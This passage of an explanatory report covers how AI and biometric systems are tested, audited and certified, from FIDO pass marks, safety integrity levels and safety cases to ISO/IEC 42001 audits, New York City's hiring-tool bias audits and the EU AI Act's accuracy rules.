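The same problem affects repeated attempts by one person. Suppose 100 people each try a reader ten times and it wrongly rejects 50 of the 1,000 attempts, or 5%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points. If five people account for all 50 failures, the formula in the annex gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Clause 7.5.3 therefore treats the number of people as more important than the number of attempts. It requires the test group to be "as large as practicable" but sets no minimum. ISO/IEC marked the standard for revision in February 2026.

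### Who sets the pass mark

The scope of 19795-1 includes checking whether a system meets a specified level of performance, but somebody else has to specify the level. Usually a certification scheme does so. One example is the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry association that promotes logging in without passwords. It has four levels for the biometric part of a login device:

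| Requirement | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of test subjects | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| False accept rate | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| False reject rate | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Fakes accepted, for each type of fake | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

For false accepts and false rejects, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval has to be below the limit, so the scheme specifies how to account for uncertainty as well as the limit itself. This requirement is easier to meet than one based on the usual 95% interval.

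The document gives two conflicting sets of limits for false accepts. Its table has the figures above, but clause 3.4.3.1 requires 1% at both versions of BioLevel 1 and 0.01% at both versions of BioLevel 2. The table is more plausible because a test of 25 people is too small to support a limit of 0.01%. Twenty-five people form only 300 pairs, and even if the reader confused none of them, the upper end of the interval would be above 0.5%.

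At the two levels with 25 subjects, the manufacturer must also present its own test data showing a false accept rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The laboratory reviews the manufacturer's report and checks whether the laboratory's own results are consistent with it. A buyer who sees "1 in 10,000" for a certified product should therefore ask whether the laboratory measured it.

The pass marks have changed. A 2017 draft limited false rejects to 3%. In 2020 the scheme raised that limit to 5% and set a 7% limit on accepted fakes, then added an easier level at 15% in 2021. These limits are judgements about security, convenience and what manufacturers can achieve, and the scheme could change them without any change to the ISO/IEC test method.

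Other schemes also separate testing from the pass criteria. NIST, for example, reports a "PASS" for fingerprint software that meets criteria in a separate American specification for identity cards. The separation is not absolute, since ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), a standard for security evaluators, has a clause headed "Minimum test sizes and maximum error rates".

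### Why the numbers mean something

NIST has tested face-recognition software for many years, and its test of one-to-one comparison covers more than 350 algorithms. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that an algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th on photographs taken at borders. With the threshold set to allow one false match per million comparisons, the algorithm failed to match 1.08% of the pairs that showed the same person.

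By the rule of 30, measuring a false match rate of one in a million takes about 30 million comparisons. Government agencies have enough pictures for this. NIST used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people in a 2019 test of searches through large databases. NIST reports that one of its fingerprint tests used 533,767 pairs of records from the same person and 1,067,530 pairs from different people.

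The results are trustworthy for reasons beyond size. The task is narrow, with the same yes-or-no question for every comparison. Agencies usually know whose picture they took, so the answers can be checked reliably. Every product is also measured on the same two types of error, which makes results comparable across years and companies.

NIST also keeps the test photographs secret. Developers submit compiled software, and in this test they can do so only once every four months, so they have little chance to tune it to the data. The bank's loan assistant has none of these advantages. People disagree about which advice is harmful, the range of possible questions is open-ended, and a new model can make new kinds of mistakes.

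Even in biometrics, a numeric target only suits a particular use. One false match per million comparisons is very good for unlocking a phone. If an airport compares each traveller with a watchlist of 100,000 people at the same threshold, about 9.5% of innocent travellers will match somebody on the list (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰). With 10,000 travellers a day, that is roughly 950 false alarms daily.

### Fake faces and fingerprints

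These error rates concern people who present their own face or finger. An attacker may instead hold up a photograph, wear a mask or use a silicone fingerprint. This is called a presentation attack, and ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), is the standard for testing defences against it.

Under 30107-3, evaluators first specify whether the attacker is an impostor, who wants to pass as someone else, or a concealer, who wants to avoid recognition. They also describe the attacks and define the item under test, which can be the detector of fakes, the whole capture device, or the full system, including the comparison of faces or fingers.

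When testers evaluate a detector alone, they count the fakes it takes for real and the real people it takes for fakes. When they evaluate a full system that checks identity, they measure how often it accepts an impostor's fake. A fake can get past the detector and still fail the identity check because it does not look enough like the victim.

Evaluators rate each "species" of fake separately. A species consists of fakes made by the same method, such as one particular way of making silicone fingerprints. An example in the introduction shows why an average across species would mislead. One system detects every fake from nine species but none from the tenth, for an average of 90%. Another detects 85% of each species. An attacker who discovers the tenth species can defeat the first system every time, so the second may well be safer despite its lower average.

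The statistical method breaks down when testers have to choose species, or types of fake. Small differences in material, thickness, moisture or temperature can change the result, and ISO/IEC says that testers could easily define tens of thousands of species for fingerprints alone. It warns that error rates from one set of fakes may not apply to another, and that a second laboratory may not be able to reproduce them. A more skilled tester might also succeed more often with the same recipe.

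The FIDO Alliance makes the problem manageable by fixing the size of the test. The laboratory tries six species of fake that take little effort and eight that take more, using fakes based on 15 people. A pass at 7% means that none of these 14 species succeeded more than 7% of the time. An untested species could still succeed more often, just as someone could still break a chatbot that a red team failed to break.

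Attackers can also bypass the camera and feed a deepfake video directly into the system. For online identity checks, the scheme requires the manufacturer to document its protection against this and the laboratory to check the documentation, but it sets no error rate that the system must meet.

### Failure rates in functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, for example a light curtain stopping a press when a hand enters. Under IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), engineers analyse the hazards, work out how much the control system has to reduce the risk, and assign one of four safety integrity levels (SIL).

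Each level has two sets of limits: a failure rate per hour for functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year, and a probability of failure per demand for functions needed less often, such as an emergency shutdown. The table adds how much testing without a dangerous failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the upper limit.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Test time without failure | Probability of failure per demand | Tests without failure |
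|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million hours (340 years) | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million hours (34,000 years) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

Engineers usually calculate the hourly rates for random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks, from data on how often each part fails, rather than by testing the whole system. Software does not wear out, and its faults are systematic, so the same conditions produce the same failure every time. For systematic faults, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher levels, on the assumption that careful work leaves few enough faults.

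That assumption is hard to apply to a neural network, because most of the prescribed methods rely on readable code and a written specification. The 2010 edition mentions AI mainly as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against that use at SIL 2 and above.

### Why testing cannot reach these rates

SIL 3 requires a rate below one dangerous failure in ten million hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years. A manufacturer could run 1,000 copies at once and finish in about three and a half years. But a single dangerous failure would raise the total needed to about 47 million hours, and a software update would change the test item, so the earlier hours might no longer count. The test conditions would also have to match real use throughout.

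Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and considered a way around it. If two independently written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, they will rarely fail together. But the reliability claim then depends on independence, and testing for independence at such low rates takes just as long as testing the combined system. In an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), 27 versions of a program, written separately from one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

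Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. If an assessor treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start, then after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten, but only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. A much stronger claim requires strong grounds for confidence from before the test. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual grounds, such as good development methods and experience with similar products, and found none that could support claims of the most extreme levels of dependability.

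In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for self-driving cars is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

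These figures are less discouraging than they were in 2016. The robotaxi company Waymo passed 100 million miles without a human driver in July 2025, so a large fleet can cover the necessary distance. However, it does so on public roads, after the decision to release the cars, and with software that changes over those miles. Injuries are also much more common than deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's method, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches the human injury rate. Extending that result to deaths assumes that a system that avoids minor crashes also avoids fatal ones, and a rare fault at high speed could make that assumption false.

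The table also shows that testing is practical for some systems. An emergency function at SIL 2 needs only 300 successful trials, provided they resemble real emergencies. The argument that testing is infeasible applies to functions that work continuously and to the highest SILs.

### Limiting and monitoring the learned part

If nobody can show that a learned component is safe enough, engineers can try to design the system so that its safety does not depend on that component. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, helps them judge how far this is necessary. It sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety, from AI that makes decisions within the safety function to AI that is kept separate so that it cannot affect that function. In between are uses such as an AI tool that helps engineers develop a conventional safety system.

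TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No known set of methods is enough for Class III. ISO/IEC's follow-up project, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples.

In an invented example, a learned planner chooses a warehouse vehicle's route, and a conventional laser scanner cuts the power if anything comes within two metres. The planner steers towards a person once in 1,000 hours, and the scanner fails to stop the vehicle once in 10,000 such cases. If the two failures are independent, the vehicle hits somebody once in ten million hours, which is the upper limit on the failure rate for SIL 3. Testers could check the first figure with 3,000 hours of driving and the second with 30,000 trials of the scanner, whereas testing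 the whole vehicle would take 30 million hours.

This result holds only if the planner and the scanner fail independently, as Butler and Finelli warned. Suppose thick dust makes the planner lose track of people and also blinds the scanner, and such dust is present in 1% of the cases where the planner goes wrong. The vehicle then hits somebody about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times too often. The 30,000 trials would not reveal this if they were run in a clean laboratory. Engineers can reduce the risk by using a different type of sensor and by stopping the vehicle whenever the scanner gets no clear signal, but only if they have anticipated the shared cause.

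Monitoring also requires a simple rule for what is dangerous, such as "something is within two metres". Recognising that a child behind a parked car is about to run out takes more than a simple rule, and a conventional monitor that could do it would make the neural network unnecessary. A monitor that braked for every parked car would make the car unusable. Stopping is also not always safe, since a car on a motorway cannot just cut its power as a warehouse vehicle can. The approach therefore works well for machines in controlled spaces and much less well for the perception systems of self-driving cars.

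### Arguing safety from several kinds of evidence

When a system's safety does depend on a learned component, developers have to combine incomplete evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. It links AI development to existing vehicle safety standards. Developers derive requirements for the AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, check that the data covers the relevant conditions, test the component and monitor it in use. They then have to explain why this evidence makes the component safe enough, without a general error rate to aim for.

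Such an explanation is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The safety case breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each has its own evidence. For the warehouse vehicle, the claims could be that the scanner detects people at two metres, that the brakes stop the vehicle within that distance, and that the planner cannot override the scanner. Laboratory trials, braking tests and a review of the wiring would support them. The safety case needs a claim about the planner's accuracy only to estimate how often the scanner has to act.

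A safety case for a pedestrian detector is much weaker. Its developer might cite a low error rate on test pictures, millions of simulated crossings and a good road record, but combining these helps only if they have different weaknesses. The test pictures may contain few children at night, the simulator may have been built from the same pictures, and the road record may be too short.

A polished argument can hide such gaps. The standard example is the safety case for the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had missed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a hot pipe and left about 40% of the identified hazards open. According to the review, a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined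 the whole safety case.

Nancy Leveson generalised the criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. Leveson wanted analysts to look instead for ways the system could be dangerous. An argument's structure can also make it look stronger than it is. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

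Defenders of safety cases reply that a prescriptive checklist can also hide weak evidence, and that an explicit argument at least gives critics something to attack. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes making such attacks part of the method. The developer must record every known reason to doubt a claim, called a defeater, and either answer it or state that the doubt remains. This addresses Leveson's objection if the people looking for defeaters have the time, access and independence to find them. But it cannot replace missing data. An honest developer of the pedestrian detector might conclude that nobody knows how often it misses children at night, and would then have to restrict the car to daytime or collect the evidence.

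## What laboratories, auditors and certificates can attest

A hospital buying a model for finding tumours in scans can accept the supplier's claims about the model's performance, run its own checks or rely on an independent body. All three are forms of conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. How much the hospital learns depends on what the assessor examined. A laboratory's test report covers the performance of one version of the model. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, covers how a company runs its AI work, so a company can hold one even if its model performs badly.

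### Suppliers, customers and independent bodies

In conformity assessment, the supplier is the first party, the customer is the second party and an independent body is the third party. A supplier's own declaration is quick and cheap, and the supplier knows the model best, but it has a reason to judge the model favourably. A hospital buying the model has no such reason and can test it on its own patients' scans, but it may lack the staff to do this properly. If fifty hospitals bought the model, each would also have to repeat the same work. An independent body can do the work once for all of them, and the supplier usually pays.

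A supplier can declare that its model conforms, but only a third party can certify it. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, who both work for Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, go further and reserve certification for accredited bodies. Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is competent for stated tasks. In practice, firms without accreditation also sell certificates, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name and check which tasks the accreditation covers. A laboratory accredited to test pacemaker batteries cannot rely on that accreditation when testing tumour models.

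The ISO/IEC 17000 series has a separate standard for each kind of independent body. The table applies four of them to the tumour model.

| Standard | What the body examines | What a positive result could mean here |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories | One test item, by a stated method | Version 2.3 found 80 of the 100 tumours in a given set of scans |
| ISO/IEC 17065, product certification | A product, against the requirements of a certification scheme | The model meets the scheme's requirements |
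| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with 42006, management-system certification | How an organisation runs its AI work | The supplier has working procedures for developing and testing models |
| ISO/IEC 17029, validation and verification | A claim that somebody makes | The evidence supports the supplier's claim that the model found 80% of tumours at three hospitals last year |

A laboratory reports a result, such as a score of 80%. Whether that score is good enough is a separate decision, unless the customer or a scheme has set a limit. ISO/IEC 17029 uses "verification" to mean confirming a claim about something that has already happened, such as last year's results, and "validation" to mean confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible, such as the claim that the model will also work at a fourth hospital. Software engineers use both words more broadly.

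Product certification would suit the hospital best, because it concerns the model itself. The certification body could combine laboratory tests, an inspection of the training data and an audit of the supplier. But certification needs a scheme that lists the requirements, and Kuch and Kirmes point out that AI lacks both suitable schemes and agreed quantities to measure. For instance, no standard specifies how much bias in a dataset is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42007, which will offer guidance on designing such schemes, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

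Until these gaps close, Kuch and Kirmes recommend assessing neural networks indirectly, through the supplier's management system and through monitoring. They call management-system certificates "the only trust anchor available" for complex models. That seems too strong. The laboratory's result of 80 tumours out of 100 is only an estimate, but it is direct evidence about the model, which a certificate for the supplier's procedures does not provide.

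### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks about testing

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Annex A lists 38 controls. The organisation decides which it needs and records its choices in a statement of applicability, with reasons for leaving any out.

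Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI system, and to specify criteria for using these measures. The accompanying guidance suggests covering test methods, the choice of test data, release criteria and acceptable error rates, but gives no numerical values. An auditor therefore holds the organisation to its own criteria. If the organisation required at least 80% sensitivity but released a model that reached 75% without explaining why, the auditor should report a nonconformity.

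An initial certification audit has two stages. The auditors first review the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. They then interview staff and examine records to see whether people follow the procedures. In the supplier's case, they might pick a few models and trace each one from its risk assessment through the test plan and results to the decision to release it. Surveillance audits follow at least once a year, and the certificate normally lasts three years.

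Auditors check only a sample, so they can miss problems. Suppose a supplier has 40 models and skipped the required tests on four of them. If the auditors pick five models at random, they have a 57% chance of missing all four.

In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a certificate from the certification body Schellman for the AI management system behind four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Amazon Q Business, an assistant for company staff; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Customers can learn from the certificate which services AWS runs under the certified system, but not how many words Transcribe gets wrong, because Schellman certified AWS's procedures and not Transcribe's accuracy. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies from putting a management-system mark on a product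 in a way that suggests the product itself conforms.

A product certification body can still use a 42001 certificate within its own scheme to avoid testing the same thing twice, according to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (2025). The hospital's certifier could then accept the supplier's procedures as already examined and concentrate on the model.

### Claiming conformity with a testing standard

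A supplier can claim conformity with TS 42119-2 without a certificate, but it must meet every applicable "shall", including those in 29119-2 and 29119-3. If it relies on tailored conformance, it should list the processes it left out and explain why. A verifiable claim might read: "We tested version 2.3 in accordance with ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025, with tailored conformance to 29119-2; the attached list gives the omitted processes."

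Companies often choose looser wording. SGS, a large testing and certification company, offers AI testing "aligned with" the ISO/IEC 42119 series (*Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series*, 2026). ISO and IEC give that phrase no fixed meaning, and only Part 2 of the series had been published when SGS made the offer. A customer would have to ask SGS which requirements its testers meet.

Nobody can claim conformity with a document that contains only guidance, because it has no requirements to meet. ISO/IEC describes its planned specification on red teaming, 42119-7, as guidance. If the published text contains no requirements, a red team can say that it used the document, but not that it conformed to it.

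### When the system changes after the test

A test report covers only the version that the laboratory tested. Few AI systems stay the same for long, because suppliers retrain models, fix software and change prompts, and companies that host models can replace them without the user doing anything. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) gave the same questions to two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

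A deployed system can also get worse without any change to it if the data it receives changes over time. This is called drift, and it can happen when a hospital installs new scanners or begins to treat older patients.

Retesting after every change would be safest but expensive, and a change to the colour of a button would not justify repeating a clinical test. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effects. A few new words in a prompt can shift a score by several points, and retraining can adjust millions of parameters but barely affect the answers. Organisations have three main ways of dealing with this.

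| Approach | When somebody checks the system | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated testing | After changes that the organisation considers important, or at fixed intervals | The organisation, its customer or a certification scheme |
| A change plan approved in advance | Before releasing each planned change | The manufacturer proposes them and a regulator reviews them |
| Continuous assessment | At set intervals and whenever a new model goes into use | The provider, sometimes with an outside body's agreement |

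**Repeated testing** is simple, but small tests often miss considerable drops in performance. Suppose the old version of the tumour model finds 80% of tumours and the new one finds only 72%. If the hospital tests each version on 100 different tumours, the difference will not be statistically significant about three times in four. Using the same scans for both versions makes a real difference easier to detect, but a supplier that sees the results each time will gradually tune the model to those scans.

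An unchanged average can also hide a change in which cases the model gets right. If both versions find 80 of the same 100 tumours, the new one may miss ten that the old one found and find ten that the old one missed. Doctors who have learned where the old model fails will then check the wrong cases. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that, for this reason, an update that makes a model more accurate can make the people working with it less accurate.

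The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses **change plans** to authorise some changes to a device in advance. Congress gave the scheme a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer that applies to sell a device can include a "predetermined change control plan" that lists the changes it intends to make, describes the method for developing and testing each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan's method and meets its acceptance criteria.

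The supplier of the tumour model might plan to retrain it for two new types of scanner and release each update only if the updated model finds at least 80% of the tumours in a fresh set of scans. Extending the model to children would fall outside that plan. The FDA reviews such criteria case by case, and its guidance contains no general limit on how far a model's behaviour may change. Manufacturers generally need a new application for a change outside the plan if it could "significantly affect" safety or effectiveness, but they have to judge for themselves what is significant.

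Small permitted losses can also add up. If the criterion lets each update be one percentage point worse than the version before it, ten updates could lower sensitivity from 80% to 70% while still complying with the plan. Also comparing every update with the first authorised version would prevent this.

**Continuous assessment** replaces occasional tests with automatic measurements. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) specifies a method in which the provider turns each legal or other requirement into a metric with a limit, and software checks the metric on a schedule. The provider can record the resulting conformity status itself, give an outside assessor access to the evidence, or use the evidence to obtain a certificate. A certification body could also monitor the data continuously and withdraw a "living certificate" when results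 deteriorate.

One of ETSI's examples concerns a model that forecasts sales for an online shop. Every day, software compares current data with the training data by means of the population stability index. To calculate it, the provider divides the data into groups and adds up the following term for each group:

(current share − training share) × ln(current share / training share)

Suppose cheap, medium and expensive products made up 50%, 30% and 20% of orders in the training data and now make up 30%, 30% and 40%. The three terms are 0.10, 0 and 0.14, which add up to an index of 0.24. ETSI cites a common rule of thumb that values from 0.1 to 0.25 mean moderate drift. The provider in the example has set its limit at 0.20. When the index reaches 0.27, the system's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)" and the provider has about a week to retrain the model.

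The index measures changes in the inputs, not errors in the forecasts. If a competitor opens and sales of the same products at the same prices fall by half, the forecasts will be badly wrong, but the product mix and the index may hardly change. The mix could also change without making the forecasts less accurate. A provider that can compare forecasts with actual sales should therefore monitor forecast errors too.

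ETSI requires providers to justify their limits by the intended use but does not set the limits. In its other example, a support assistant conforms if no more than 0.5% of its outputs and log entries contain personal data. With 100,000 outputs and log entries a month, up to 500 could expose somebody's name or phone number and the assistant would still conform. The example report shows 0.3%, but that figure comes from a scanner that can miss cases. If the scanner caught only half the cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.6%, above the limit. ETSI requires providers to identify such sources of uncertainty.

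Under the ETSI specification, stakeholders approve the metrics and limits at the start, and again only after "significant changes" to the system, its data or its requirements. The specification does not define "significant". The retraining in the sales example changes both the model and its data, so a provider could defend either seeking fresh approval or keeping the old metrics. A customer can avoid this argument by listing in the contract which changes require a new test, such as a new base model, a new group of users or a fall of more than two points on an agreed set of questions.

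### What studies of AI audits found

Much of the evidence on how AI audits work in practice comes from New York City. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the rules under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public.

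The auditor has to group candidates by sex and ethnicity and calculate an impact ratio for each group. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

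Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The larger problem was that in 16% of the audit reports, the auditors had used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some had produced the scores with a random-number generator, so their audits contain no information about the tool.

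Most audits (83%) lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Auditors are not allowed to fill these gaps with estimates, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), so they leave such people out. This can hide a large disparity. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but the sex of 30 other applicants is unknown. If all 30 were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 130, or 35%, and the ratio would be 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst-case calculation to the published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%. The worst case is unlikely, but many of the reassuring results are in doubt even under the milder assumption.

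The city's rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this can leave out the people most exposed to bias. The audits also show little about change over time. Gerchick and colleagues found both a 2023 and a 2024 report in 13 cases, but without version numbers they often could not tell whether a different result came from a different tool.

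An audit that looks only at the final outcome can also miss bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines a public employment agency in Barcelona where women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant disparity. But at the shortlisting stage, the ratio was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline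 with test questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

New York City's auditors need no accreditation, and they work without an agreed pass mark or agreed rules on data. The city's experience shows what can happen when a law demands audits before anyone has settled these points, so it is only a partial test of certification. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every audit report should contain, none of which requires data beyond what the organisation already holds.

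### Competent and independent assessors

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the New York law and concluded that it does not clearly define an independent auditor. The market is also small, and three firms produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even where most of the demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm failed anyone.

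ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about who may certify an AI management system. In the final draft, clause 5.2.2 bars certification bodies from advising their 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They may not carry out a client's internal audits either, even under another name. SGS offers both 42001 certification and advice on AI risk management, which the draft permits as long as no client buys both.

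The draft also requires the certification body to define what its auditors must know about AI, the relevant law and the client's business. The certification body decides how deep that knowledge must be, and an accreditation body then has to judge whether it is enough. No single auditor needs to know everything, because the certification body can assemble a team. The rules on audit time take account of how many people work on the client's AI systems, with adjustments for other factors. These adjustments matter a great deal because ten people can run a model that affects millions.

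ISO/IEC (2025) published 42006 in July 2025, eight months after AWS announced its 42001 certificate, so the bodies that issued the earliest 42001 certificates could not have followed the final text. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) describes AI management systems as a new certification market that needs its own competence criteria.

Even when certification bodies are banned from consulting, they usually depend on fees from the companies they assess, and those companies can take their business elsewhere. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the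 auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Repeating measurements would also be harder for AI systems, because two honest teams can get different scores. A regulator or a large customer could still copy the design by choosing the auditor and having a second laboratory retest a sample of systems.

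### The case for certification and the case against

The best argument for management-system certificates is that they have improved results in other fields. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American industrial facilities. Those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers accounted for the possibility that cleaner companies were more likely to seek certification. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, just as 42001 sets no error rates. Regular outside audits may be enough to make managers keep records and fix problems they would otherwise postpone.

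Certification also saves work, since one audit can serve many customers, and mutual recognition lets a supplier use the result abroad. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practising auditors of such systems, proposes judging AI systems against fixed criteria, as auditors judge company accounts. For New York's law, the criteria would cover the supplier's governance and risk assessment as well as the impact ratios. Fixed criteria give an auditor less room to overlook a problem and let readers see what "passed" means.

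An auditor can certify a manufacturer's procedures without detecting fraud in its products, as happened with the French company PIP. From 1997 the German certification body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system behind PIP's breast implants. It made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never had the implants themselves examined. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law did not generally require unannounced visits or product checks unless there were signs of a problem, so an auditor could have followed the rules and missed the fraud.

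Critics also argue that certificates favour large companies, which can more easily afford the paperwork, and that customers read too much into them. If a hospital skips its own tests because it saw "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" in a brochure, the certificate has made its patients less safe. There seems to be no study yet like Potoski and Prakash's that compares the AI systems of companies with and without 42001 certification. Such a study would be harder to do than theirs, because factories already measured their emissions in common units and AI suppliers have no equivalent measure.

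The hospital can reduce these risks by asking for the supplier's statement of applicability and release criteria as well as the certificate. The statement would show whether the supplier excluded the control on verification and validation, and the criteria would show what it considers good enough to release. Neither replaces a test report for the version the hospital is about to buy.

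## Showing conformity with the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will soon require tumour-detection models and similar AI systems sold in the EU to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose. It leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The first standard to gain legal effect covers quality management, so suppliers still have to work out what level of accuracy the law requires.

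### What Article 15 requires

The relevant rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first group is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as choosing job applicants, scoring exams and judging whether people are creditworthy. The second group is defined by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. AI that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires an independent assessment of the product. The bank's loan model from earlier belongs to the first group and the hospital's tumour model to the second.

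Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout its life. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but neither article gives numerical values for the accuracy level or the thresholds.

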